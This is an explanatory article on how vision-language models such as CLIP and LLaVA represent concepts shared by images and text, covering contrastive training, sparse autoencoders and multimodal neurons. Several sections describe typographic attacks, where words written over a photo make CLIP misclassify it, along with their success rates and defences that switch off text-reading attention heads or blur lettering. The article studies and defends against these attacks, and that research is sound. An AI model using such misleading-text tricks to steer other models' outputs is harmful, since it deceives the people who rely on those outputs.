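# Interpretability of vision-language models: features shared by images and text

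## How vision-language models are built and what a shared feature is

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal workings as well as its outputs. A vision-language model is a neural network that processes both images and text. Researchers want to know whether such a model has one internal representation of a dog, which both a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" activate, or separate representations for pictures and words. This matters because researchers developed many of their tools for looking inside language models on text alone, including tools for detecting harmful requests, and those tools carry over to images only to the extent that the model represents images and text similarly.

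A neural network turns its input into vectors (lists of numbers) and passes them through a series of layers. The values the layers produce are its activations. Most research on vision-language models concerns two designs. A CLIP-type model is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, that learn to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. A multimodal language model is a language model that also receives images as vectors, which it processes alongside the vectors for words.

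### CLIP: two encoders and one space

Researchers at OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained it on 400 million images with accompanying text. Its image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and its text encoder does the same for a caption. CLIP then multiplies each vector by a learned matrix, a step called linear projection, so that both have the same number of dimensions. It scales every vector to length 1, so the dot product of two vectors equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

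The contrastive loss measures how badly the model matches pictures to captions within a batch. For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $u_i$ be the vector of image $i$, $v_j$ the vector of caption $j$, and $\tau$ the temperature, a small positive number that training also adjusts. The loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

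The left-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image $i$ out of all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right image for caption $i$.

Suppose a batch holds just two pairs, a dog photo with the caption "a dog" and a car photo with the caption "a car", and the encoders currently produce these cosines:

| | "a dog" | "a car" |
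|---|---|---|
| dog photo | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| car photo | 0.2 | 0.4 |

With $\tau = 0.1$, the four entries become 3, 1, 2 and 4. The probability of the right caption is $e^3/(e^3+e^1) = 0.88$ for the dog photo and also 0.88 for the car photo. Given a caption, the probability of the right photo is 0.73 for "a dog" and 0.95 for "a car". The negative logarithms of these four probabilities average 0.154, compared with 0.693 for guessing.

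The matched pairs in this example are far apart, since a cosine of 0.3 is an angle of about 73 degrees. Adding 0.5 to every cosine in the table would leave the loss at exactly 0.154, because only the differences within a row or a column count. With $\tau = 0.01$, the same table gives a loss of about 0.00001, which would leave training almost nothing to correct. Real CLIP batches are much harder because they contain 32,768 pairs, so each image has 32,767 wrong captions. Even then, the right caption only has to be closer to the image than the wrong ones are, and need not coincide with it. Image vectors and text vectors can therefore occupy different regions of the shared space, a separation called the modality gap.

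### LLaVA: following an image into a language model

CLIP can rank captions but cannot write them. A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. It looks up a vector for each input token, and each layer then reads from these vectors and adds to them. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, connected CLIP's image encoder to Vicuna, an open language model, and named the result LLaVA. Their connection was a single matrix:

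$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

$Z_v$ is the image encoder's output vectors, $W$ is the learned matrix, and $H_v$ is the resulting image tokens, which are vectors of the same size as the language model's word vectors. The component that connects the encoder to the language model is called a projector. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network and used a higher-resolution version of the encoder. Much of the research on open models uses the resulting model, LLaVA-1.5, or close relatives of it.

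LLaVA-1.5 resizes an image to 336 × 336 pixels and cuts it into squares of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives the $24 \times 24$ grid of 576 patches that *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) describes. Each patch becomes a vector. The encoder's 24 layers (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026) pass information between these vectors, so in a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the vector for a patch of lawn may come to carry information about the dog. LLaVA-1.5 takes the vectors from the second-to-last layer, and the projector maps each one from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, the width of the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna's residual stream (*OnceSelect*, 2026). The resulting 576 image tokens join the tokens of the user's question in one sequence, which goes through Vicuna's 32 layers. Vicuna generates its answer one token at a time.

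An image token does not always describe its own patch. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often the image token that responded most strongly to an object's concept lay inside the box drawn around that object. They trained models around a small Gemma language model and found that this happened 20% of the time with CLIP as the image encoder and 93% of the time with DINOv2, which learns from images without captions. They attribute the difference to CLIP's training objective, which rewards a summary of the whole picture.

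LLaVA does not use CLIP's text encoder, and it takes patch vectors from the image encoder before the projection into CLIP's shared image-text space. The alignment CLIP learned between images and captions therefore does not automatically carry over to the language model, and the projector has to learn its own mapping from patch vectors to the language model's inputs.

Liu and colleagues trained the original LLaVA in two stages, keeping the image encoder frozen throughout. They first trained only the matrix $W$ on 595,000 image–caption pairs, with the language model also frozen. They then trained $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions, descriptions and reasoning about images, which text-only GPT-4 had written from captions and object coordinates. Both stages trained the model to increase the probability of the correct answer text. Liu and colleagues describe the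 first stage as aligning image features with the word embedding space, but no term in the objective compares an image token with the vector of any word. If the image tokens for a dog resemble the word "dog" at some layer, the resemblance developed because it helped the model predict the answers.

In the LLaVA-1.5 study, replacing the single-matrix projector with a two-layer network improved performance slightly. The score on MME, a test of visual perception, rose from 1323.8 to 1355.2, and accuracy on the question-answering test GQA rose from 46.8% to 47.3%. The change matters more for interpretability. A matrix maps each direction in the encoder's space to one fixed direction in the language model's space, whatever else the picture contains. With a two-layer network that has a nonlinearity in the middle, the same change to a patch vector can shift the image token differently depending on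 the rest of the patch vector.

### What is public about frontier assistants

Public information about how commercial assistants process images is mostly about token counts. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, Claude processes images in patches of 28 × 28 pixels, each of which counts as one "visual token". A picture of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels therefore uses 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. Recent Claude models accept up to 4,784 tokens per image and scale down larger pictures. OpenAI counts patches of 32 × 32 pixels for GPT-6 Astra and multiplies the count by 1.2 for billing, so a picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels has 1,024 patches and is billed as 1,229 tokens. According to Google's *Media resolution*, Gemini 3 and 4 use about 1,120 tokens per image by default, and between 280 and 2,240 depending on the setting.

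None of this establishes whether the patches pass through a separate encoder and projector, as in LLaVA, or go more or less directly into the main network. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes a transformer with "native multimodal support" for text, vision and audio inputs, which could mean either arrangement. Outside researchers also lack access to these models' activations, so evidence about features in frontier assistants has to come from the companies themselves. It is unclear whether results from LLaVA apply to these models.

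### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations. A feature here is a direction that stands for one recognisable concept, and the further the activations extend along it, the more strongly the concept is present. A single number in an activation vector rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise.

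A space of 4,096 dimensions has only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model presumably has to represent many more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks do this by using directions that are almost perpendicular, of which a high-dimensional space has vastly more. Because these directions overlap slightly, concepts interfere with each other, but the interference is tolerable as long as few concepts are present at once.

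A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo superposition. It rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the standard form. For an activation vector $x$, the encoder computes a strength for each latent, that is, each coordinate of the SAE:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i}\cdot x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i)$$

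ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of directions, one per latent:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{i}$$

Training minimises the average, over many activation vectors, of

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{i}\|$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. Every active latent adds to the right-hand term, the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The factor $\|W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i\|$ is the length of the decoder direction. Without it, the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

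As a two-dimensional example, suppose three concepts have the directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $d_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$, spaced 120 degrees apart. The SAE's encoder and decoder both use these directions, with no biases. For the activation $x = (2, 0.1)$, the dot products are 2, −0.91 and −1.09. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the reconstruction is $2d_1 = (2, 0)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.01 for the error plus 0.2 for the penalty, or 0.21. The SAE could reproduce $x$ exactly by also using some of $d_2$, but the penalty would then be about 0.217, which is more than the total loss from using $d_1$ alone. If two concepts are present at once, as in $x = d_1 + d_2$, the encoder gives each a strength of 0.5 instead of the true value of 1, and the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. With three concepts in two dimensions, the method therefore works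 only when concepts appear one at a time.

Templeton and colleagues worked on a very different scale, training three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues call the latents "features", but it is safer to distinguish the two terms because a latent may not correspond to a single concept.

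A latent can correlate with a concept without the model using that latent, so researchers test for use by intervening on the model's activations. Steering means adding or subtracting a direction in the activations to change the model's output. Ablation means removing a component or direction, usually by setting its activation to zero or to an average value, to see what the model can no longer do.

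### Three meanings of "shared"

A cross-modal feature represents the same concept in images and text. A paper that reports one may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

*Same activation* means that one unit, a neuron or a latent, becomes active both on pictures of the concept and on text about it. This is the easiest kind of sharing to show. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that responds to both mentions and photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge, although they had trained the SAE on text alone.

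*Same direction* means that the concept shifts the model's activations the same way whether it appears in an image or in text. A unit's activation cannot show this, because it measures only how far the activations extend along one line, not anything perpendicular to that line.

*Same effect* means that a direction found in one modality changes the model's behaviour when researchers apply it to the other. For example, researchers might compute a direction from sentences about dogs, subtract it from the image tokens of a photograph of a dog, and find that the model no longer mentions the dog.

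The first can hold without the other two. Suppose that in some layer a photograph of a baseball game moves the activations along $(0.8, -0.6)$, while a sentence about baseball moves them along $(0.8, 0.6)$. A unit that measures the first coordinate reads 0.8 for both, so it counts as a shared baseball unit by the test of activation. But the cosine similarity between the two directions is only 0.28. Suppose also that later layers make the word "baseball" more likely in proportion to the second coordinate. Then adding the text direction makes the word more likely, adding the image direction makes it less likely, and adding the unit's own direction, $(1, 0)$, has no effect on it.

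Baseball is also one of the cases that Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) measured in CLIP in *Same Concept, Different Directions*. They trained one SAE on image vectors and another on text vectors, then looked for latents that became active together on matching image–caption pairs. The image and text latents for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but their directions had a cosine distance of 0.42, an angle of about 55 degrees. Some of that distance may come from the SAEs, because their decoder directions only estimate the directions CLIP uses. If the measured distance is accurate, a single latent pointing midway between the two directions would register about 89% of full strength on either, and a researcher looking only at activations would see one shared feature. Lee and colleagues prove that something similar happens in a simplified SAE with too few latents, which merges distinct image and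 text directions into one.

Evidence of effect has its own weakness, because a text direction with a cosine of only 0.58 to the image direction still pushes the activations partly along it, and a strong enough push may change the output. Kravets and colleagues changed what a model reported about particular objects in a picture, for instance from a running dog to a running cat, by adding and subtracting text directions at the relevant image tokens. But they had trained the projector with an extra loss term that forced image tokens to fit the text SAE. Their result shows that a model can have shared directions in the sense of effect, though it is much weaker evidence that an ordinary LLaVA has them.

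### Four kinds of input

"Image" and "text" are ambiguous. They can describe whether an input reaches the model as pixels or as text tokens, or whether it depicts a thing or names it. These two properties vary independently, so an input that looks like text can reach the model as pixels, and vice versa.

| | Depicts a dog | Names a dog |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives as pixels | a photograph of a dog | a picture of the written word "dog" |
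| Arrives as text tokens | a dog in ASCII art, or SVG code that draws one | the typed word "dog" |

ASCII art is a drawing made of typed characters, and SVG is a format that describes a drawing in code, for example by giving the centre and radius of a circle. Both enter a language model as ordinary text. Anthropic lists JPEG, PNG, GIF and WebP as the image formats Claude accepts, so an SVG drawing goes in as text unless someone first converts it to pixels.

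A picture of a written word passes through the image encoder, which has to recognise the letters from their shapes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* lists reading text in images among the tasks CLIP learned in training. The best-known early finding in the field is that some neurons in CLIP respond both to pictures of a thing and to pictures of its written name. These neurons are in the image encoder, which never receives a text token, so they connect the two cells in the top row of the table, not a photograph with typed text.

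Comparing a photograph of a dog with the typed word "dog" changes both the route and the form at once. If a latent responds to only one of these inputs, either difference could be the cause. Comparing a picture of the word with the typed word changes only the route. So does comparing a photograph with ASCII art, though only roughly, because drawings made of characters are crude. Text in an image can also be harder to read than typed text. Anthropic warns developers that small lettering and heavy compression can cause this problem for Claude. So when a model treats a screenshot of a sentence differently from the same sentence typed out, researchers need to check that it could read the screenshot before they conclude anything about how it represents the meaning.

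## Neurons in CLIP that respond to pictures and to written words

Research on features shared by images and text began with single neurons in CLIP. A neuron is one unit in a layer of the network, and its activation is a single number. In March 2021, two months after OpenAI announced CLIP, Goh, Olah and colleagues reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that some neurons in the image encoder respond to photographs of a subject, drawings of it and pictures of its written name.

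These neurons are called multimodal, after a finding in neuroscience. In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues described neurons that responded to particular people, in epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted in their brains. According to Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, one neuron in the hippocampus responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry as Catwoman, to drawings of her and to the text "Halle Berry", but not to other famous actors.

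Goh and colleagues give the example of neuron 244 in the penultimate layer of RN50x4, a CLIP model. It responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, real spiders, comic-book drawings, spider-themed icons, and a picture of the word "spider". It also responds to other heroes and villains from the Spider-Man films and comics. For contrast, they show a person-detecting neuron from Inception v1, an older image classifier. That neuron responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawn faces or text.

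### How Goh and colleagues examined neurons

Goh and colleagues studied CLIP models that process images with a ResNet, a network that slides small filters across the picture. They surveyed the last layer of filters in four of these models and concentrated on RN50x4, which has about 2,560 neurons in that layer.

Goh and colleagues studied each neuron in three ways. They used feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of an image step by step to raise the neuron's activation, to produce a picture of what the neuron responds to. They also collected the dataset images that activated the neuron most strongly, and rendered English words as pictures to find which words activated it most. Ordinary feature visualisation works badly for a neuron that responds to both faces and lettering, because it tends to produce an image of both at once or only one of them. They therefore added a term to the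 optimisation that steers the picture towards a chosen theme, such as faces or text.

They inspected a sample of 50 neurons by eye and judged 76% to be interpretable. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, each recognisable on its own, and they could not interpret the remaining 6%. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the 76% figure runs from 64% to 88%.

A label based only on the images that activate a neuron most strongly can also be wrong for most of the neuron's activity. For a few neurons, Goh and colleagues sampled images at every level of activation and had a person label them without seeing the level. Over 90% of the images that activated a Donald Trump neuron by more than 30 standard deviations were related to him. An East Africa neuron was less consistent. Flags and country names activated it most strongly, but at medium levels, which are far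 more common, it responded mostly to people's ethnicity.

### People, regions and emotions

Goh and colleagues sorted the neurons into families, including religions, brands, holidays, art styles and counting, and studied three of the families closely. Most people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own, and Trump was the only person with one in every model they examined. A person neuron also responds, more weakly, to people associated with that person. The Trump neuron, for example, responds to Mike Pence.

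About 4% of the neurons in RN50x4 represent geographic regions, by a conservative count. They respond to a region's place names, architecture, clothing and the faces of its most common ethnicity, and many respond to the region's location on a world map even if the map has no labels. Emotion neurons respond to facial expressions, body language and words. A happiness neuron, for example, responds to smiles and to the written word "joy".

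Some neurons link a religion or a place to a harmful stereotype. One responds to pictures of the words "Terrorism", "Attack" and "Horror", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". To check whether the association was limited to one neuron, Goh and colleagues compared activation vectors for pictures of words, after subtracting the average over 10,000 words. The vector for "Terrorist" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with the one for "Muslims", the highest they observed for any word that did not contain "terror". Another neuron links illegal immigration to Latin America. OpenAI also reported a neuron that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

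Goh and colleagues point out that a neuron for a sensitive subject does not by itself make a model prejudiced. A neuron for hateful content, for instance, could help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that rebuts it. But there is some evidence that CLIP uses stereotypes. They found that a neuron for Asian culture is among the image neurons that raise an image's match with sentences about feeling "pressured".

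### What these neurons have in common with text

CLIP received all of these stimuli, including the words, as pixels, and Goh and colleagues use "text" to mean text that appears in images. The Spider-Man neuron is therefore part of the image encoder and is not shared with the text encoder. It also differs from the image-responsive neurons found in text-only language models. Goh and colleagues considered alignment between the two encoders less interesting because CLIP's training objective directly rewards it.

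The single-neuron results are evidence that pictures and written words activate the same neurons. Comparisons of whole vectors also show that CLIP places written words near others with similar spellings as well as similar meanings. The nearest neighbours of a picture of the word "xbox" included "Gaming", "Nintendo" and "Playstation", but also "Box" and "Lightbox". CLIP could also recognise scripts such as Arabic and Chinese, but Goh and colleagues found no sign that it connected any word in them to its meaning.

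They did connect image neurons to the text encoder at one point, where the two encoders meet. Ignoring some spatial detail, they approximated the match between a picture and a caption as

$$\frac{n^{\top} W t}{\|n\|\,\|t\|}$$

where $n$ lists the activations of the image neurons, $t$ is the caption's vector and $W$ is a fixed matrix. For a given caption, $W t$ assigns a weight to every image neuron. The weights for "I feel jealous" fell mainly on neurons for success and grumpiness, and those for "I feel bored" on relaxation and grumpiness. As a test, they raised the activation of the top neuron while CLIP processed a blank image, and the match with the emotion word went up. So these neurons do affect how well an image matches typed words, though this says nothing about whether the text encoder has a corresponding unit.

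Studying single neurons also misses a lot of what CLIP represents. CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, but OpenAI found no San Francisco neuron and suggested that the information might lie along a direction in activation space instead. Other neurons respond to several things that are only superficially related, such as Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Researchers usually use sparse autoencoders to separate the meanings of such neurons.

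### When a label overrides the object

If a neuron responds to both a thing and its name, its activation doesn't show which of the two is in the picture. Suppose a classifier scores "dog" as twice the activation of a dog neuron and "piggy bank" as twice the activation of a finance neuron. A photograph of a dog activates them at 3 and 0, so "dog" wins by 6 to 0. If someone writes dollar signs across the photograph and the finance neuron rises to 5, "piggy bank" wins by 10 to 6, even though the dog neuron's activation is still 3.

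CLIP has a finance neuron that responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Goh and colleagues used it to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank, which they called a typographic attack. In another case, they wrote "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. When they wrote "pizza" over a picture of a chihuahua, CLIP gave "pizza" a probability of 83.7%, and the probability of "Chihuahua" fell from 17.5% to 1.5%.

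They then measured how often the attacks worked on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The lettering changed between 7% and 8.5% of the pixels.

| Text on the image | Intended wrong answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

Goh and colleagues found "shark" by searching through short class names, but the other three by looking for neurons sensitive to particular text. Those three are good evidence for their account, because they predicted the errors by inspecting neurons and then produced them. Still, 36.4% is well short of reliable, and the experiment does not isolate the neurons responsible for each error.

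The weakness is widespread in later models. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), misleading text in photographs caused an average drop in accuracy of 26% across the 99 vision-language models tested on a benchmark called SCAM.

### Splitting the image vector by attention head

Many later CLIP models use a transformer instead of a ResNet as the image encoder. Alongside the patch vectors, this encoder processes an extra vector called the class token, which collects information from the patches in the attention layers and becomes the image vector at the end. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head adds a weighted sum of transformed patch vectors to the class token. Other layers, called MLPs, transform each vector separately.

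All of these components add to the same residual stream, so the final vector is a sum. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this to separate the contributions. Leaving aside normalisation, the image vector is

$$u = P z_0 + \sum_{l} P m_l + \sum_{l,h,i} c_{i,l,h}, \qquad c_{i,l,h} = \alpha_i^{l,h}\, P\, W^{l,h} z_i^{l-1}$$

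Here $z_0$ is the initial class token, $m_l$ is the output of the MLP in layer $l$, and $P$ is the projection into CLIP's shared space. The term $c_{i,l,h}$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ contributes from position $i$. It equals the attention weight $\alpha$ times the vector at that position after the head's matrix $W$ transforms it. Every term is a vector in the shared space, so researchers can compare it directly with the vector of a caption.

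Most of the direct contribution comes from the last four attention layers. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of all the MLPs in a large model, ViT-L, with their averages, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Replacing the early attention layers' direct contributions also made little difference. These tests don't measure what early layers contribute indirectly by changing the input to later ones.

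To label a head, they collected its contributions across many images and compared them with sentences ChatGPT had written. Their algorithm, TextSpan, selects the sentence whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's output, removes that direction and repeats. In ViT-L, the top sentences for one head were about colours and those for another were about counting. The top five for head 8 in layer 22 each named a different letter, as in "A photo with the letter V".

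Some heads fit their labels much better than others, but the labels were accurate enough to help improve the model. In the Waterbirds test, a model classifies birds in pictures where the background is often misleading. Gandelsman and colleagues removed heads associated with the misleading cue, which raised accuracy from 48% to 73% on the group of pictures the model had classified least accurately.

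*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) studied the older, ResNet-based kind of CLIP, whose final step also uses attention. This kind has few attention heads relative to the number of concepts it learns, so each head encodes several. The study therefore split the image vector into contributions from pairs of one neuron and one head, and compared each contribution with text.

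### Switching off the heads that read

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced errors caused by text in images to particular attention heads in five transformer-based CLIP models. They first trained linear classifiers on the class token at each layer, one to identify the object in the image and another to identify a word written over it. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the layers, while accuracy for the word stayed low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half and ended above 99% in every model.

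To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues added words at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the image patches fell on the lettering. In the smallest model, ViT-B, a few heads had much higher shares than the rest, all in the second half of the network. Starting with the highest share, they switched off heads one at a time by setting each head's contribution to the class token to zero. They kept a head off only if that improved accuracy on mislabelled images, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by one percentage point. This removed 8 of 144 heads in ViT-B and 26 of 576 in the largest model.

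On ImageNet-100 pictures with a wrong word added, the repair raised accuracy by 16.7 to 22.1 points, depending on the model. On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 images with misleading handwritten notes, it raised accuracy by 11.9 to 16.6 points. Accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures changed by less than 0.7 points, and the worst loss on any ordinary test was 1.74 points, in recognising aircraft. In a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions, misleading text cut accuracy on one melanoma test from 84.1% to 62.1%, and the repair raised it to 81.4%.

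The repaired models are worse at reading text, because the heads that cause typographic errors also do much of CLIP's useful reading. On a word-recognition test with a short list of candidate words, ViT-L's accuracy fell by 30.3 points to 35.5%.

Hufe and colleagues also tried a much simpler defence, which finds any text in the picture with a standard text detector and blurs it. This did better than switching off heads in all five models. The largest gap was 79.6% against 68.8% accuracy on mislabelled ImageNet-100 pictures, and blurring lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most 0.3 points. However, blurring has to run on every image, whereas switching off heads adds no computation after the one-off search for them.

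Two studies from 2026 improve on the search for heads. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, consider what a head copies from the lettering as well as how much attention it pays to it. They draw random directions in the head's output space. For each direction, let $V_j$ be how far the content of patch $j$ extends along it and $A_j$ the attention weight on that patch. The patch's score is

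$$a_j = A_j\,(V_j - F), \qquad F = \sum_k A_k V_k$$

which is positive when the patch carries more of the direction than the weighted average $F$. They count a head as a reading head if its positive scores are unusually concentrated on patches with text. The search takes under a minute per model and needs 1,280 images without class labels.

The other study, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), trains a sparse dictionary, which is closely related to a sparse autoencoder, on the heads' outputs. It also offers a version of its method that suppresses a head only when its contribution to the class token is larger than usual for a picture without text. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over five CLIP models. PAINT is another set of images with handwritten notes, and Defense-Prefix is an earlier method that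 adds a learned token to the captions.

| Method | Ordinary ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 81.5 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 |
| Dyslexify | 81.0 | 68.5 | 72.2 |
| Random directions | 81.0 | 71.7 | 74.7 |
| Sparse dictionary, always on | 81.1 | 70.8 | 71.6 |
| Sparse dictionary, only when needed | 81.2 | 69.4 | 70.5 |

Differences of a few tenths of a point in the ordinary-image column mean little, since Hufe and colleagues' own unrepaired models averaged 81.2%. Suppressing heads only when needed helps some models more than the averages show. In the largest model, it cut the worst loss on ordinary pictures from 2.9 points to 0.4. The trained dictionary has no clear advantage over random directions, which did better on both attack sets here. With a different rule for choosing heads, the dictionary scored 82.4% on a third set, against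 78.7% for random directions, but that set has only 180 images.

These repairs protect the class token, but LLaVA and similar models pass patch vectors to the language model, and Hufe and colleagues warned that text could still reach it through those vectors. Liu, Ye and colleagues tested the random-direction method on the image encoders of seven multimodal language models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families, setting the reading heads' outputs to zero at every patch. The largest average gain in answering questions about mislabelled images was 1.7 points, from 44.4% to 46.1% in the smaller Gemma model, and the larger InternVL model gained nothing, though they describe the gains as substantial. Perhaps the search missed some heads, since these encoders often have no class token and they used the top-left patch as a stand-in. Enough of the lettering may also survive in the patch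 vectors for the language model to read it.

Editing the picture avoids having to find the right heads. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) replaces text that seems likely to affect the answer with two different irrelevant texts and checks whether the model's answers agree. Without access to the models' internals, it reports a recovery rate of 67.9% to 75.0% and a harm rate of 0.5% to 1.1% across four vision-language models.

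## Sparse autoencoders on image encoders

Many CLIP neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train sparse autoencoders on image encoders, hoping to find latents that each respond to only one. The method is the same as for language models, except that the activation vectors come from a layer of the image encoder.

### Which vectors the SAE learns from

Researchers can train the SAE either on patch vectors or on whole-image vectors (the class token or CLIP's final image vector). An SAE trained on whole-image vectors can indicate that a photograph contains a dog, but not where the dog is. A patch-level SAE gives each latent an activation on every patch, so researchers can map where in the picture the latent is active. LLaVA's projector receives only patch vectors, so an SAE placed between CLIP and the language model has to work at patch level.

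In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a large CLIP model's activations for ImageNet photographs. They trained most of the SAEs on the class token at one of four layers or on the final image vector. For experiments with LLaVA, they used two randomly chosen patch vectors from each photograph.

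The SAE described earlier controls sparsity through a penalty, so researchers can only adjust the number of active latents indirectly. A Top-K SAE replaces the penalty with a fixed limit, keeping the $K$ largest latent activations for each vector and setting the rest to zero. Pach and colleagues used a version called BatchTopK with $K = 20$. It applies the limit to the average across a batch, so a crowded street scene can use more than 20 latents and a blank wall fewer.

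They also trained Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls. These arrange the latents in nested groups and minimise the sum of several reconstruction errors:

$$\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\|v-\hat{v}_{1:m}\|$$

Here $v$ is the encoder's vector, $\hat{v}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction that uses only the first $m$ latents, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of group sizes. The smallest group has to approximate every image's vector on its own, so it should learn broad concepts, while the later latents learn finer ones.

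Pach and colleagues tested whether the groups of latents in a Matryoshka SAE match the levels of the biological hierarchy. They trained the SAE on wildlife photographs from iNaturalist, with group sizes equal to the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the dataset. For each latent, they measured how far down the tree of life its top images still shared an ancestor. The average depth was 3.33 for the first group, 2.92 for the second and 4.06 for the last. Later groups were more specialised overall, but they matched the biological hierarchy only loosely.

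### The monosemanticity score

Pach and colleagues call a unit monosemantic if it responds to a single concept. Their score measures how similar the images that activate the unit are to each other. For latent $k$, it is

$$\mathrm{MS}_k=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m} a_n a_m}$$

where $a_n$ is the latent's activation on image $n$, rescaled so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. The similarity $s_{nm}$ is the cosine between the vectors of images $n$ and $m$ in a separate encoder, usually DINOv2.

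Suppose a latent has activations of 1 and 0.8 on two photographs of parrots and 0 on a photograph of a ruler. The parrot photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0 to the ruler. Only the parrot pair has any weight, so the score is 0.9. If the activation on the ruler were 0.5, the three pairs would have weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, and the score would drop to 0.42.

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs, $N(N-1)$, instead of the total weight. This formula cannot produce the scores Pach and colleagues report, because a latent active on 1% of the images could score at most about 0.0001.

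These are their results for Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP's final image vector, which has 768 dimensions. The last column is the share of variance the SAE reconstructs.

| Units | Best score | Average score | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 raw neurons | 0.01 | 0.01 | – |
| 768 latents | 0.82 | 0.16 | 66.8% |
| 3,072 latents | 0.89 | 0.23 | 74.1% |
| 12,288 latents | 0.91 | 0.19 | 77.6% |
| 49,152 latents | 1.00 | 0.13 | 78.2% |

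Even when the SAE had no more latents than there were neurons, about 90% of the latents scored higher than the raw neurons, so the improvement does not come only from having more units. Making the SAE wider raised the best score, but the average peaked at 3,072 latents. A perfect score in a very wide SAE isn't strong evidence of a clear concept, since a latent that is active on only two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1.

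The raw neurons' scores are probably misleading. A raw neuron usually takes both positive and negative values, so after rescaling, an image in the middle of its range still has a weight of about 0.5. Almost every pair of photographs therefore contributes to the score, which ends up near the average similarity of two random photographs. This would explain why the raw neurons' scores are almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.0002 at this layer. A neuron whose 16 strongest images all showed parrots could still score 0.01. A latent is exactly zero on most images, so those images don't affect its score. When Pach and colleagues measured similarity with another CLIP model instead of DINOv2, raw neurons averaged 0.48 and latents between 0.52 and 0.63, depending on the SAE.

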